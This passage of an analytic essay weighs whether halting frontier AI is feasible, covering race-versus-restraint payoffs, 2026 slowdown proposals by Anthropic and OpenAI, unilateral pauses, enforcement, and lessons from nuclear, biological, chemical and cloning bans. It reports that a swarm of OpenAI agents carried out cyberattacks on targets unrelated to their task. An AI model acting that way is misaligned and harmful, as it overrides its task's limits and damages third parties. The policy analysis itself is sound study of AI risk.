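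Two countries in this position would need reassurance more than enforcement. With these numbers, each should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 57% chance that the other will too. Even fairly weak verification might provide that much confidence. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling here, because a country that assumes its rival will race has a reason to race too, which gives its rival the same reason.

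He also describes a more hopeful case, in which each extra project adds to the danger. Suppose both countries build superintelligence, their safety efforts succeed or fail independently, and one failure is enough to kill everyone. Humanity would then have a 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% chance of surviving, and a mutual race would be worth 0.14. You would do better to hold back (0.16) even if you knew your rival was rushing.

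### Parties who doubt the danger

This changes if a country thinks its own AI is fairly safe. Rushing alone is worth 1 minus the risk from its own AI, so if the country puts that risk below 37%, rushing alone beats the 0.63 it expects if both countries stop. It would then rush even if it were certain that its rival had stopped. Verification alone can't hold such a country back, because it doesn't change how dangerous the country thinks its own AI is.

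The threshold depends on how much a country wants to lead. A country that valued a world nobody dominates at 0.9 rather than 0.7 would rush alone only if it put its own risk below 19%. More ambitious governments therefore have to believe the risk is higher before they will stop.

Doubt also makes countries still above the threshold harder to reassure. A country that puts its own risk at 40% rather than 50% would need to be 88% confident, rather than 57%, that its rival was holding back.

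A country just below the threshold might still want a binding agreement. At a 30% risk, rushing alone is worth 0.70, mutual restraint 0.63 and a mutual race 0.43. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the country would like everyone to stop but would cheat if it could, so an agreement would need penalties as well as inspections. Krueger and MIRI could fairly call this a coordination problem too.

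What remains is not a coordination problem if the leading country is confident enough to prefer racing to a halt. Suppose a country thinks either side's AI has only a 5% chance of causing extinction and gives itself an 80% chance of finishing first. It would value the race at 0.84 and even a risk-free halt at only 0.70. There is no joint outcome that both this country and a frightened rival would prefer to racing. Carlsmith acknowledges that some actors may rush whatever others do and may not want an agreement that slows everyone down.

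People can be seriously worried about AI and still fall below the threshold. Amodei, for instance, estimated a 10–25% chance of catastrophe, although this wasn't an estimate of the risk from Anthropic racing alone, and he may not give leadership the value used in the example. He wrote in his November essay that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland replied that this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Better inspections would not settle their disagreement about how hard alignment is.

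Others doubt that the danger is close. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, accepts that AI could do great harm but sees no realistic way for it to kill everyone within the next three years. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says the views in it are independent.) Anyone who agrees with Decker has little reason to accept a costly halt now, even if others comply fully.

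People who want to stop don't all agree about whom to persuade. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, writes that some of the people around her treat the public as a wild force that it would be risky to awaken. She doesn't think involving the public is very dangerous, and she thinks the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little. That comparison will persuade only people who already accept that the danger is large.

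### Why the company heads don't agree to stop

In her April 2026 essay, Grace makes the best case that assurance should be easy. She suggests that the company heads (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei) could simply talk to one another and to China's leader. She asks whether people so rich, clever and powerful really couldn't agree to pause, bring in the other people they need and work out how to check compliance.

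One reply was that most of these people hold borrowed power. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis may keep their influence only while their companies keep making progress. Musk owns more of his business but still needs capital from people who expect growth. On this account, the four could sincerely want to stop and still be unable to deliver their companies. (The same commenter thought the Chinese leader's power probably depended on AI the least.)

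A joint pause would solve part of this problem, since no company would lose customers to the other three. But investors could still lose interest in the whole industry. The company heads would have to persuade the investors as well, or ask governments to mandate the pause.

Recent events suggest that the heads have some freedom, at least for small delays. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Eleven days later it announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A halt would cost investors far more than a six-week delay, so this is weak evidence about how they would react to one.

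Other commenters questioned whether the heads want to stop at all. Some heads may talk about danger partly because it makes their products sound powerful. Others may believe that their own company would build superintelligence safely and their rivals would not. Each of them would then see something like Carlsmith's table, but with a low risk in their own row. One commenter thought that nothing would happen until powerful people felt afraid themselves. If so, the answer to Grace's question is that most of the difficulty is persuasion.

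### The slowdown proposals of 2026

In June, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause development if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports that the company also warned against slowing alone, because less cautious developers might carry on and make everyone less safe. This is an assurance problem of the kind in Carlsmith's example, since Anthropic says it might want to stop, but only if others do.

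In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools would help assure each country that the others were also complying. But governments would have to want the tools first, and the letter was an attempt to persuade the American government to support them.

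Amodei's position in September shows that events can persuade people. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind for two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to its task. He worried that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

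Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly an employee's access. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its competitors. The evaluators would help with assurance, because rivals are more likely to believe an outsider than a company's own promises. Amodei added that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, so even companies that all wanted to slow down might need a government's help.

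Amodei proposed slowing progress rather than halting it, and hoped that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

His November essay proposed a legal waiting period, initially 60–90 days, before companies could use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a shorter version on its own, waiting 14 days before it uses its most advanced models in this way, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lifland estimates how much time these measures would buy:

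| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |

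Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low, and all the estimates are very uncertain. Still, they suggest that what a company will do alone is small compared with the years a halt is supposed to provide. The 14-day wait is more useful as practice and as a sign to rivals that Anthropic might keep a larger promise.

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's November essay. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show that their safeguards work before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as confidence in alignment grew. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI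 Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. They also argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

Two leading rivals therefore say they would accept restraint that applied to both. The task seems to be moving from persuading each to accept limits towards assuring it that the other will comply, but they haven't settled on the same restraint. OpenAI would limit how capable AI becomes, while Amodei's waiting period would limit how fast one model can help build the next. Parties who all want some limit can still disagree on which one, particularly if each party's proposal would suit its own business better.

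### How governments responded

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine).

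Amodei thought the accord supported steps similar to the evaluators he had proposed. Audits could give companies some assurance about one another. But the American government could have done far more, because it has the power to make every company in the country slow down at the same time. Carlsmith regards it as a basic function of a state to solve coordination problems that private actors won't solve themselves. A government that has this power but chooses a voluntary accord probably isn't convinced that a binding slowdown is worthwhile, so the main failure within the United States in 2026 looks like one of persuasion.

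China's position is harder to classify. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 said that AI should always remain under human control, but it also opposed obstructing other countries' AI development. In 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline gives modest assurance to governments that both want to avoid an accident. Neither commits China to stop building more capable AI, and the United States hasn't offered a halt that China could accept or reject. This evidence doesn't show whether the Chinese government needs to be reassured that others would also halt or persuaded that a halt is worthwhile.

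### Whether to stop alone

If everyone is waiting for someone else to stop, one company or country could go first. Scott Alexander argued against this in *Against SURA* in October 2026. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is his name for the view that companies should stop now, their safety-minded employees should quit, and countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whether or not anyone follows. He describes them as doing this "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway", as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

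Alexander would still prefer a pause by everyone, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C. Under this plan, the companies most concerned about alignment would get as far ahead as they could, then pause together at the most dangerous point. They would use their lead to make one AI safe and release it just before less careful companies caught up. If they dropped out now, they would have no lead to use. Decker agrees, and expects an early pause to let the trailing companies catch up, which would force everyone to take greater risks.

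In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving proposes that a frontier company stop its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too, while moving staff to alignment and product work rather than firing them. If other companies did not pause in response, it would resume training. The company could begin the pause quickly because it could first define the pause to fit its own teams, then work with other companies on a stricter common definition.

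The earlier example shows why the condition matters. A mutual race is worth 0.33 to you. If you stop for good, you get 0.63 if your rival follows and 0.16 if it doesn't, so stopping is worthwhile only if your rival is at least 36% likely to follow. Now suppose you pause but are prepared to resume, and the delay cuts your chance of finishing first from 50% to 40%. You still get about 0.30 if your rival doesn't follow, so the pause is worthwhile if your rival is 10% likely to follow.

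A conditional pause also gives your rival a better reason to pause. A rival that puts the risk from its own AI at 30% would keep going if you stopped permanently, because developing AI alone is worth 0.70 to it and mutual restraint only 0.63. If it knows you will resume unless it pauses, refusing leads to a race, which is worth about 0.48 to it even with its improved chance of finishing first. So it should pause, provided you can tell whether it has.

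That last condition is a serious difficulty. Irving himself says a conditional pause isn't simply easier to ask of a company than an unconditional one. The company would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and why, and companies rarely act on that kind of evidence. The calculation also includes only one rival. With five rivals, each with an independent 50% chance of following, all five would follow only about 3% of the time, although a pause by some of them might still help.

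Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a pause by everyone is the best plan, that it may not happen, and that people should prepare for that too. But he expects that reasonable calls to stop would do more good than harm even under Plan C, though he is unsure. His simplest argument is that somebody helping to build a thing that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related criticism of Anthropic in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei calls the company's strategy a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company leads others to copy its safety practices. He admits that this works better when the company is in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore also pulls others into the race to superintelligence, which is a poor trade if the safety practices they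 copy are inadequate.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He argues that it amounts to saying that we are the good guys and so we should accelerate, which openly nationalist supporters of the race also say. He appeals to a principle he learned from Alexander's older essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. Plan C fails this test because if every developer believes it is the careful one, all of them would race under the plan.

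Alexander replied that he had never suggested giving up on a bargain (quoted at length in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). He wants a mutual pause first and a pause among the most careful companies second. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree, but he rejects the idea that the better side should then surrender. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting because war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

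Pace offers different analogies. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should then reward the citizens or arrest them too.

Pace's example includes a government that can arrest both groups, but no authority can do that to Ukraine and Russia or to the nuclear powers. Pace's analogy fits American companies better, because their government could stop all of them, so one company might pause partly to persuade the government to act. Alexander's analogies fit the United States and China better. They count against a permanent stop by one country, but not against the pause that Lifland recommends, after which the United States would resume if China refused a deal.

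### Compelling those who refuse

Governments already compel companies to meet safety rules. Carlsmith points out that nuclear plants and airlines must make detailed safety cases, and thinks it would be reasonable to demand at least as much from a company whose mistake could kill everyone. A government could enforce this without going to war, by taking away the licence or chips of a company that refused.

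No equivalent authority exists between countries. Carlsmith doubts that a world government with a monopoly on force would be desirable, even if it greatly reduced the risk from misaligned AI, because concentrating so much power is dangerous in itself. A coalition could instead use sanctions and, as a last resort, the military strikes that MIRI's draft treaty permits.

Under the same illustrative numbers, this could lead to war. Suppose you have stopped, and your rival is about to build superintelligence alone. That outcome is worth 0.16 to you, while forcing your rival to stop would be worth 0.63. Even if you considered war as bad as extinction, force would look worthwhile as long as the chance of war was below about 75%.

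If your rival thinks its AI has only a 5% chance of causing extinction, it values building alone at 0.95 and a halt at no more than 0.70. It would give way only if it thought that continuing carried more than about a 26% chance of war. If it believes your threat, you get a halt without fighting, but if it thinks you are bluffing, you could end up at war even though both of you acted sensibly by your own estimates.

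The 75% figure should worry supporters of a halt too. It assumes the 60% risk is accurate. A government that was wrong about that risk could start a war to prevent a disaster that was never likely. The threatened country might also respond by hiding its project, speeding it up, or using its military to protect its data centres.

Refusing to sell chips is much less dangerous than bombing a data centre, and it could work well against a small country with no chip industry. It would work less well against a country with a large stock of chips. Nobody could safely compel the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons. A halt needs both to join willingly, so either one would have to be persuaded if it did not already want to stop. If both joined, they could put heavy pressure on other countries, but a smaller country with nuclear weapons or a powerful ally might still refuse.

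## What past bans on dangerous technologies show

MIRI offers nuclear non-proliferation as evidence that countries already know how to solve this kind of problem. If past bans had reliably kept dangerous technologies from being built, that would support describing a halt as a known fix, even though its design is unfinished. The four most useful comparisons are the bans on nuclear weapons, on biological weapons, on chemical weapons, and on human cloning and heritable gene editing.

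### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and those that had them promised not to share the technology. The nuclear-armed countries also agreed to negotiate disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons.

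Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In March 1963, when there were four, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have the capability by the 1970s. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) traces this forecast to a secret study by Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might acquire weapons by 1973. China and Israel did. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six weapons and dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any.

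The treaty was not the only reason nuclear weapons spread less than Kennedy forecast. Three months after his warning, and before the treaty existed, the CIA's *National Intelligence Estimate NIE 4-63* (1963) concluded that nuclear weapons would not spread widely within ten years. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that most countries weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against the bomb. American and Soviet protection made the bomb less useful to their allies, while export controls, sanctions and occasional air strikes made it harder and riskier for everyone else to pursue.

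Inspectors missed secret nuclear work. Under the basic agreement, they check the sites and materials that a country declares. In the 1990s the IAEA discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme. It responded with stricter rules, which apply only in the roughly 140 countries that have accepted them. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

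The biggest help in controlling nuclear weapons was that a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only specialised plants can produce. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that a power station can run safely without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, so inspectors can distinguish fairly clearly between peaceful and military work.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty never made the leading powers stop building nuclear weapons. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 of them aimed at each other. A halt to AI would require the United States and China to give up the technology themselves as well as deny it to others. The treaty is a poor precedent for that kind of self-restraint, although it is a good one for two rivals jointly restraining third countries.

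### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax and killed at least 60 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President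 Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Talks on adding inspections to the convention collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

This suggests that whistleblowers are a less reliable way to expose a covert AI project than the earlier example assumed. That example gave each worker a 1% chance per year of exposing the project. If the Soviet programme had an average of 20,000 workers for 15 years, that is about 300,000 person-years of work before Pasechnik defected, which suggests a rate thousands of times lower. Soviet scientists risked far more than an employee in California would, and the rewards and asylum that Scher proposes might help. But a government with Soviet-style control over its people is also the most likely to run a large covert project successfully.

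The ban was also hard to enforce through physical controls, because germs multiply from tiny samples and the equipment for growing them is also used to make vaccines. Restrictions on AI research would face a similar difficulty, since forbidden experiments can look much like permitted ones. The countries that complied with the biological ban mostly had little use for the weapons. The United States, for example, had renounced its own programme in 1969, when it already had a large nuclear arsenal.

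### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, agreed in 1993 and in force since 1997, has much stronger written provisions. Members declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check them. According to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*, the convention had 193 members by December 2025, and the OPCW had overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile by 2023.

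Any member can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another member country. The OPCW's council can block one only by a three-quarters vote. MIRI's draft treaty is weaker here, because it would let the United States or China veto an inspection.

Nobody had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). There had been plenty of suspicion. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed all its chemical weapons. The next year, somebody poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok, a Soviet-developed nerve agent. In 2020, laboratories found a Novichok-type poison in the Russian opposition leader Aleksei Navalny.

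Experts interviewed in RFE/RL's *In Aftermath Of Navalny Poisoning, Chemical-Weapons Group Tiptoes Toward Unprecedented Step* explained why a country might still not request an inspection. Russia could make small amounts of a chemical weapon almost anywhere and clean up before inspectors came. If they found nothing, the accuser would lose credibility. If the accuser knew exactly where to look, sending inspectors there could expose its spies. All three reasons would apply to a small hidden data centre. In March 2026 five European countries took the milder step of formally requesting clarification, and Russia answered eight days later, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

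Even if a country did ask, some members have not made the practical arrangements. As of May 2025, 51 members had not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies inspectors could use. The draft AI treaty's promise of access within 24 hours would depend on similar routine preparations.

Inspectors can deal successfully with everything a country declares and still miss much of its programme, as they did in Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of its declared stockpile and all 27 declared production facilities. But President Assad's government kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). The other members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but this changed little.

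Inspectors made real progress in Syria only after Assad fell in December 2024, more than a decade after the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 declared locations and more than 100 others that may have been involved. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). A register of declared AI chips would likewise miss any that a government had hidden before the register began.

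The chemical weapons ban has still achieved a lot. These weapons are of limited use against troops with protective equipment, so most governments lost little by giving them up, and large factories are hard to hide. The ban has worked less well against governments that wanted small amounts for assassinations or for use against unprotected people.

### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many countries later banned cloning babies, and many also forbid pregnancies with gene-edited embryos, because any children could pass the changes on. No worldwide treaty covers either practice. The United Nations adopted a declaration against human cloning in 2005, but it isn't binding. National regulators, ethics committees and the scientific profession enforce the rules.

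Nobody is known to have cloned a baby, but gene-edited babies have been born. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later. Most scientists who commented were appalled, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

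Grace counts the genetic manipulation of humans as valuable because it could make countries more competitive. But a government would have to wait about twenty years for an edited child to grow up, and many couples who want to avoid passing on a disease can already have their embryos screened. Countries therefore gave up little by holding back. He Jiankui's gene editing was also unusually easy to detect, because he wanted recognition and had prepared videos to announce the births. Somebody secretly building superintelligence would probably not publicize it.

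### How frontier AI compares

The table gives a rough judgement of whether each feature helps or hurts a ban. The last row covers only cheats who succeed.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Cloning and gene editing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible inputs | Helps: special materials and plants | Hurts: ordinary laboratories | Mixed: factories show, small batches don't | Hurts: ordinary clinics | Helps now, but less each year |
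| Military value | Hurts: very high | Mixed: hard to control | Mixed: limited against protected troops | Helps: almost none | Hurts: high |
| Commercial value of what the ban forbids | Helps: almost none | Helps: almost none | Helps: almost none | Mixed: some, mostly distant | Hurts: very high |
| Already existed when the ban began | Hurts: yes | Hurts: yes | Hurts: yes | Helps: no | Helps: superintelligence doesn't |
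| Clear line between banned and permitted work | Helps: fairly clear | Hurts: unclear | Mixed: many chemicals have both uses | Helps: no pregnancies | Mixed: clear for large training runs, unclear for research |
| Harm from one successful cheat | Mixed: serious, but others can deter it | Hurts: possibly an epidemic | Helps: usually local | Helps: a few children | Hurts: possibly everyone |

Frontier AI has military value close to that of nuclear weapons and commercial value that none of the banned technologies had. The main factors that would make a halt easier are that superintelligence doesn't exist yet and that large training runs need many chips.

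The second advantage is less secure for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. McNamara was pessimistic in 1963 partly because the cost of acquiring nuclear weapons might fall two- to fivefold. Algorithmic progress may reduce the compute needed for a given AI capability by that much in a single year, whereas a bomb will always require uranium or plutonium.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* also objects to the comparison because AI has countless uses and is not itself a weapon, and because many people can already download and modify advanced models. These are good reasons to doubt that governments could control how people use existing AI, but they are weaker objections to a halt, which is aimed mainly at new models.

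### Whether a first instance is easier to prevent

Krueger responds to the patchy nuclear record by arguing that the first instance of a technology is easier to prevent than later ones. His example is North Korea trying to build the world's first nuclear weapon. The argument has some merit, because when nobody has a technology, no country needs it to catch up with a rival, and no company or army depends on it.

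The cases give the argument mixed support. Cloning is its best example, because a ban imposed before anyone had cloned a human has held for almost thirty years, though few people badly wanted cloned babies. Gene editing is a counterexample, because He Jiankui produced the first edited children only about six years after scientists developed CRISPR as an editing tool. The existing rules didn't stop him, though his prison sentence may have discouraged a second attempt.

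Building and using the first nuclear weapons made later restraint easier in some ways. Hiroshima and Nagasaki gave leaders a horror of nuclear war, and the countries that already had bombs could protect allies and pressure everyone else. People also knew what to look for. A halt before superintelligence would have none of these advantages. Asterisk compares AI today to nuclear science in the 1930s, when some scientists could foresee harm but nobody knew what form it would take.

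Krueger's North Korean example also involves a powerful country stopping a weak one. In reality, the United States built the first atomic bomb, and nobody was in a position to prevent it. The two countries closest to superintelligence would likewise be the hardest to stop.

Governments sometimes decide that stopping a rival's project by force is too dangerous, even when they are alarmed by it and much stronger than the rival. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test, either with the Soviet Union or through covert strikes. Lavoy recounts that Moscow rejected a joint attack and that Washington chose diplomacy, partly because its intelligence was incomplete and the fighting might have escalated. The case doesn't refute Krueger, because China's bomb would not have been the world's first.

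Krueger could make a better argument if superintelligence would kill everyone. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no country that understood this danger would want to build superintelligence. It points out that even North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them on its enemies. On this view, building superintelligence is more like starting a nuclear war, which countries have avoided since 1945, than like acquiring a bomb. The comparison works for governments that share the belief, but a government that expects to control superintelligence would see building it as much more like acquiring a bomb, and nine countries have chosen to keep nuclear weapons.

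### Bans on technologies worth having

Sceptics reply that no past ban has stopped a technology with commercial and military value comparable to that of frontier AI. The four cases support this. The leading powers exempted themselves when a technology had high military value, as with nuclear weapons, and what they did give up was usually of little use to them.

Countries have sometimes held back from technologies that had only military or only commercial value. Several that could have built nuclear weapons decided not to, although many of them relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. Grace points out that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. But this was a national restriction on a product, and no government feared that a rival would gain a military advantage from the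 vaccine.

So the sceptics are right about the record, but a missing precedent is weak evidence that something can't happen. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey observed that every country able to build nuclear weapons had done so. Only a handful of countries were able to then, and within a few decades many more could have built them but hadn't. There have also been very few technologies that leading developers thought might kill everyone. The lack of a precedent is a much better objection to the claim that halting AI development is a known fix, since halting a technology has never worked on a comparable problem.

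### How much cheating a ban can survive

All four bans have had cheats or holdouts, but three are still clearly useful. The biological ban is harder to judge because, without inspections, nobody knows how well countries are complying. An extra nuclear power makes the world more dangerous, but other countries can deter it. Russia's alleged poisonings and Syria's attacks did terrible harm, but the chemical ban is still worth having elsewhere. He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment affected three children and their families. By contrast, a covert project that built an uncontrollable superintelligence could kill the people who would otherwise respond to the breach.

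A halt would therefore need a much better record than nuclear non-proliferation. Since the treaty took effect in 1970, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built their first nuclear weapons, an average of one new nuclear power every 14 years. Suppose that covert superintelligence projects succeeded at the same average rate and at random times. The chance that none succeeded within t years would be

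e^(−t/14)

This is about 49% for ten years and 17% for 25 years. Of the four countries, only North Korea had joined the treaty before it built a bomb. Counting only North Korea raises the ten-year figure to about 84%. But a halt would have to stop non-members too, since their superintelligence would be just as dangerous.

The true rate for AI could be higher or lower. Fewer countries can make frontier chips than could eventually make a bomb, which should help, but commercial demand would make cheating more tempting and falling compute requirements would make it easier. Cheating also doesn't always succeed. Iraq hid a nuclear programme from inspectors, but they dismantled it after the 1991 Gulf War, before it had produced a weapon. A covert AI project might also need years, and others could find it in that time.

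Nuclear rules also improved after failures. India's test in 1974 led suppliers to tighten their export controls, and the discovery of Iraq's programme led to more intrusive inspections. Asterisk concludes that people shouldn't despair if early AI rules are weak, because they can be strengthened later. That is encouraging as long as the first breaches are small, such as an unregistered cluster or a banned experiment. But the nuclear regime took about three decades to mature, and during that time there was still a chance to improve the rules after a country had built a bomb.

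## What a halt would cost

The bans that worked best covered things that governments and companies could mostly do without. Superintelligence may be harder to give up, because many people who fear it also expect that a safe version could cure diseases, slow or reverse ageing and make the world far richer. A halt would delay these benefits, or prevent them if it were permanent.

Whether a halt counts as a solution depends partly on what it gives up. When countries took the lead out of petrol, people stopped breathing it in and kept their cars. A ban on cars would also have got rid of the lead, but most people would call that a trade rather than a fix, because they would have lost their cars. Like the car ban, a halt removes the danger of advanced AI by doing without advanced AI. It may still be an excellent trade, depending on how the risk of building advanced AI compares with what would be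 lost by waiting.

### Bostrom's case for accepting some risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient might die in surgery but will probably die soon without it. Bostrom objects to likening AI development to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could find cures for the diseases and the ageing that kill most of them.

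His models count only the interests of people alive today. They assume that the average person has 40 years left, and that safe superintelligence would cut everyone's yearly chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the only choice were to build superintelligence now or never, and P were the chance that it killed everyone, building would raise life expectancy as long as

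(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

A more realistic choice is between building now and building later. Bostrom assumes that safety research cuts the remaining risk by a fixed percentage each year, while 2.5% of people die each year. The table shows the delay that gives people alive today the longest life expectancy.

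| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk if built now | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None | None | None | 58 years |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

Long delays make sense here only if the risk starts high and falls slowly. If it falls quickly, people soon have little to gain by waiting longer, and if it barely falls, waiting achieves almost nothing.

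The table helps explain why people who all worry about AI want such different things. MIRI's research leadership puts the risk above 90%. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is more than 15 years even in this model. Amodei's estimate of 10–25% is nearer the 20% column, where the best delay is between eight months and 2.6 years if research makes good progress. That is close to the extra year or two he hopes for, although his estimate also covers catastrophes other than extinction.

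Some of Bostrom's results depend heavily on his assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the basic model favours building immediately. If people value each later year of life 3% less than the one before, the best delay becomes 29 years, because distant centuries of life no longer count for much. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, building immediately is best again. If extra years matter less to people who already expect to live a long time, the best delay is 4.4 years. When the risk falls by 10% a year, the same four sets of assumptions give best delays of between 6.7 and 11.3 years, so the results vary less when safety research reduces the risk faster.

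Bostrom also thinks a pause is most valuable after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely, since researchers could then study the real system and use it in their work. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is available from the start, and the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for a year, and more slowly after that. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and lowers the risk to about 26%.

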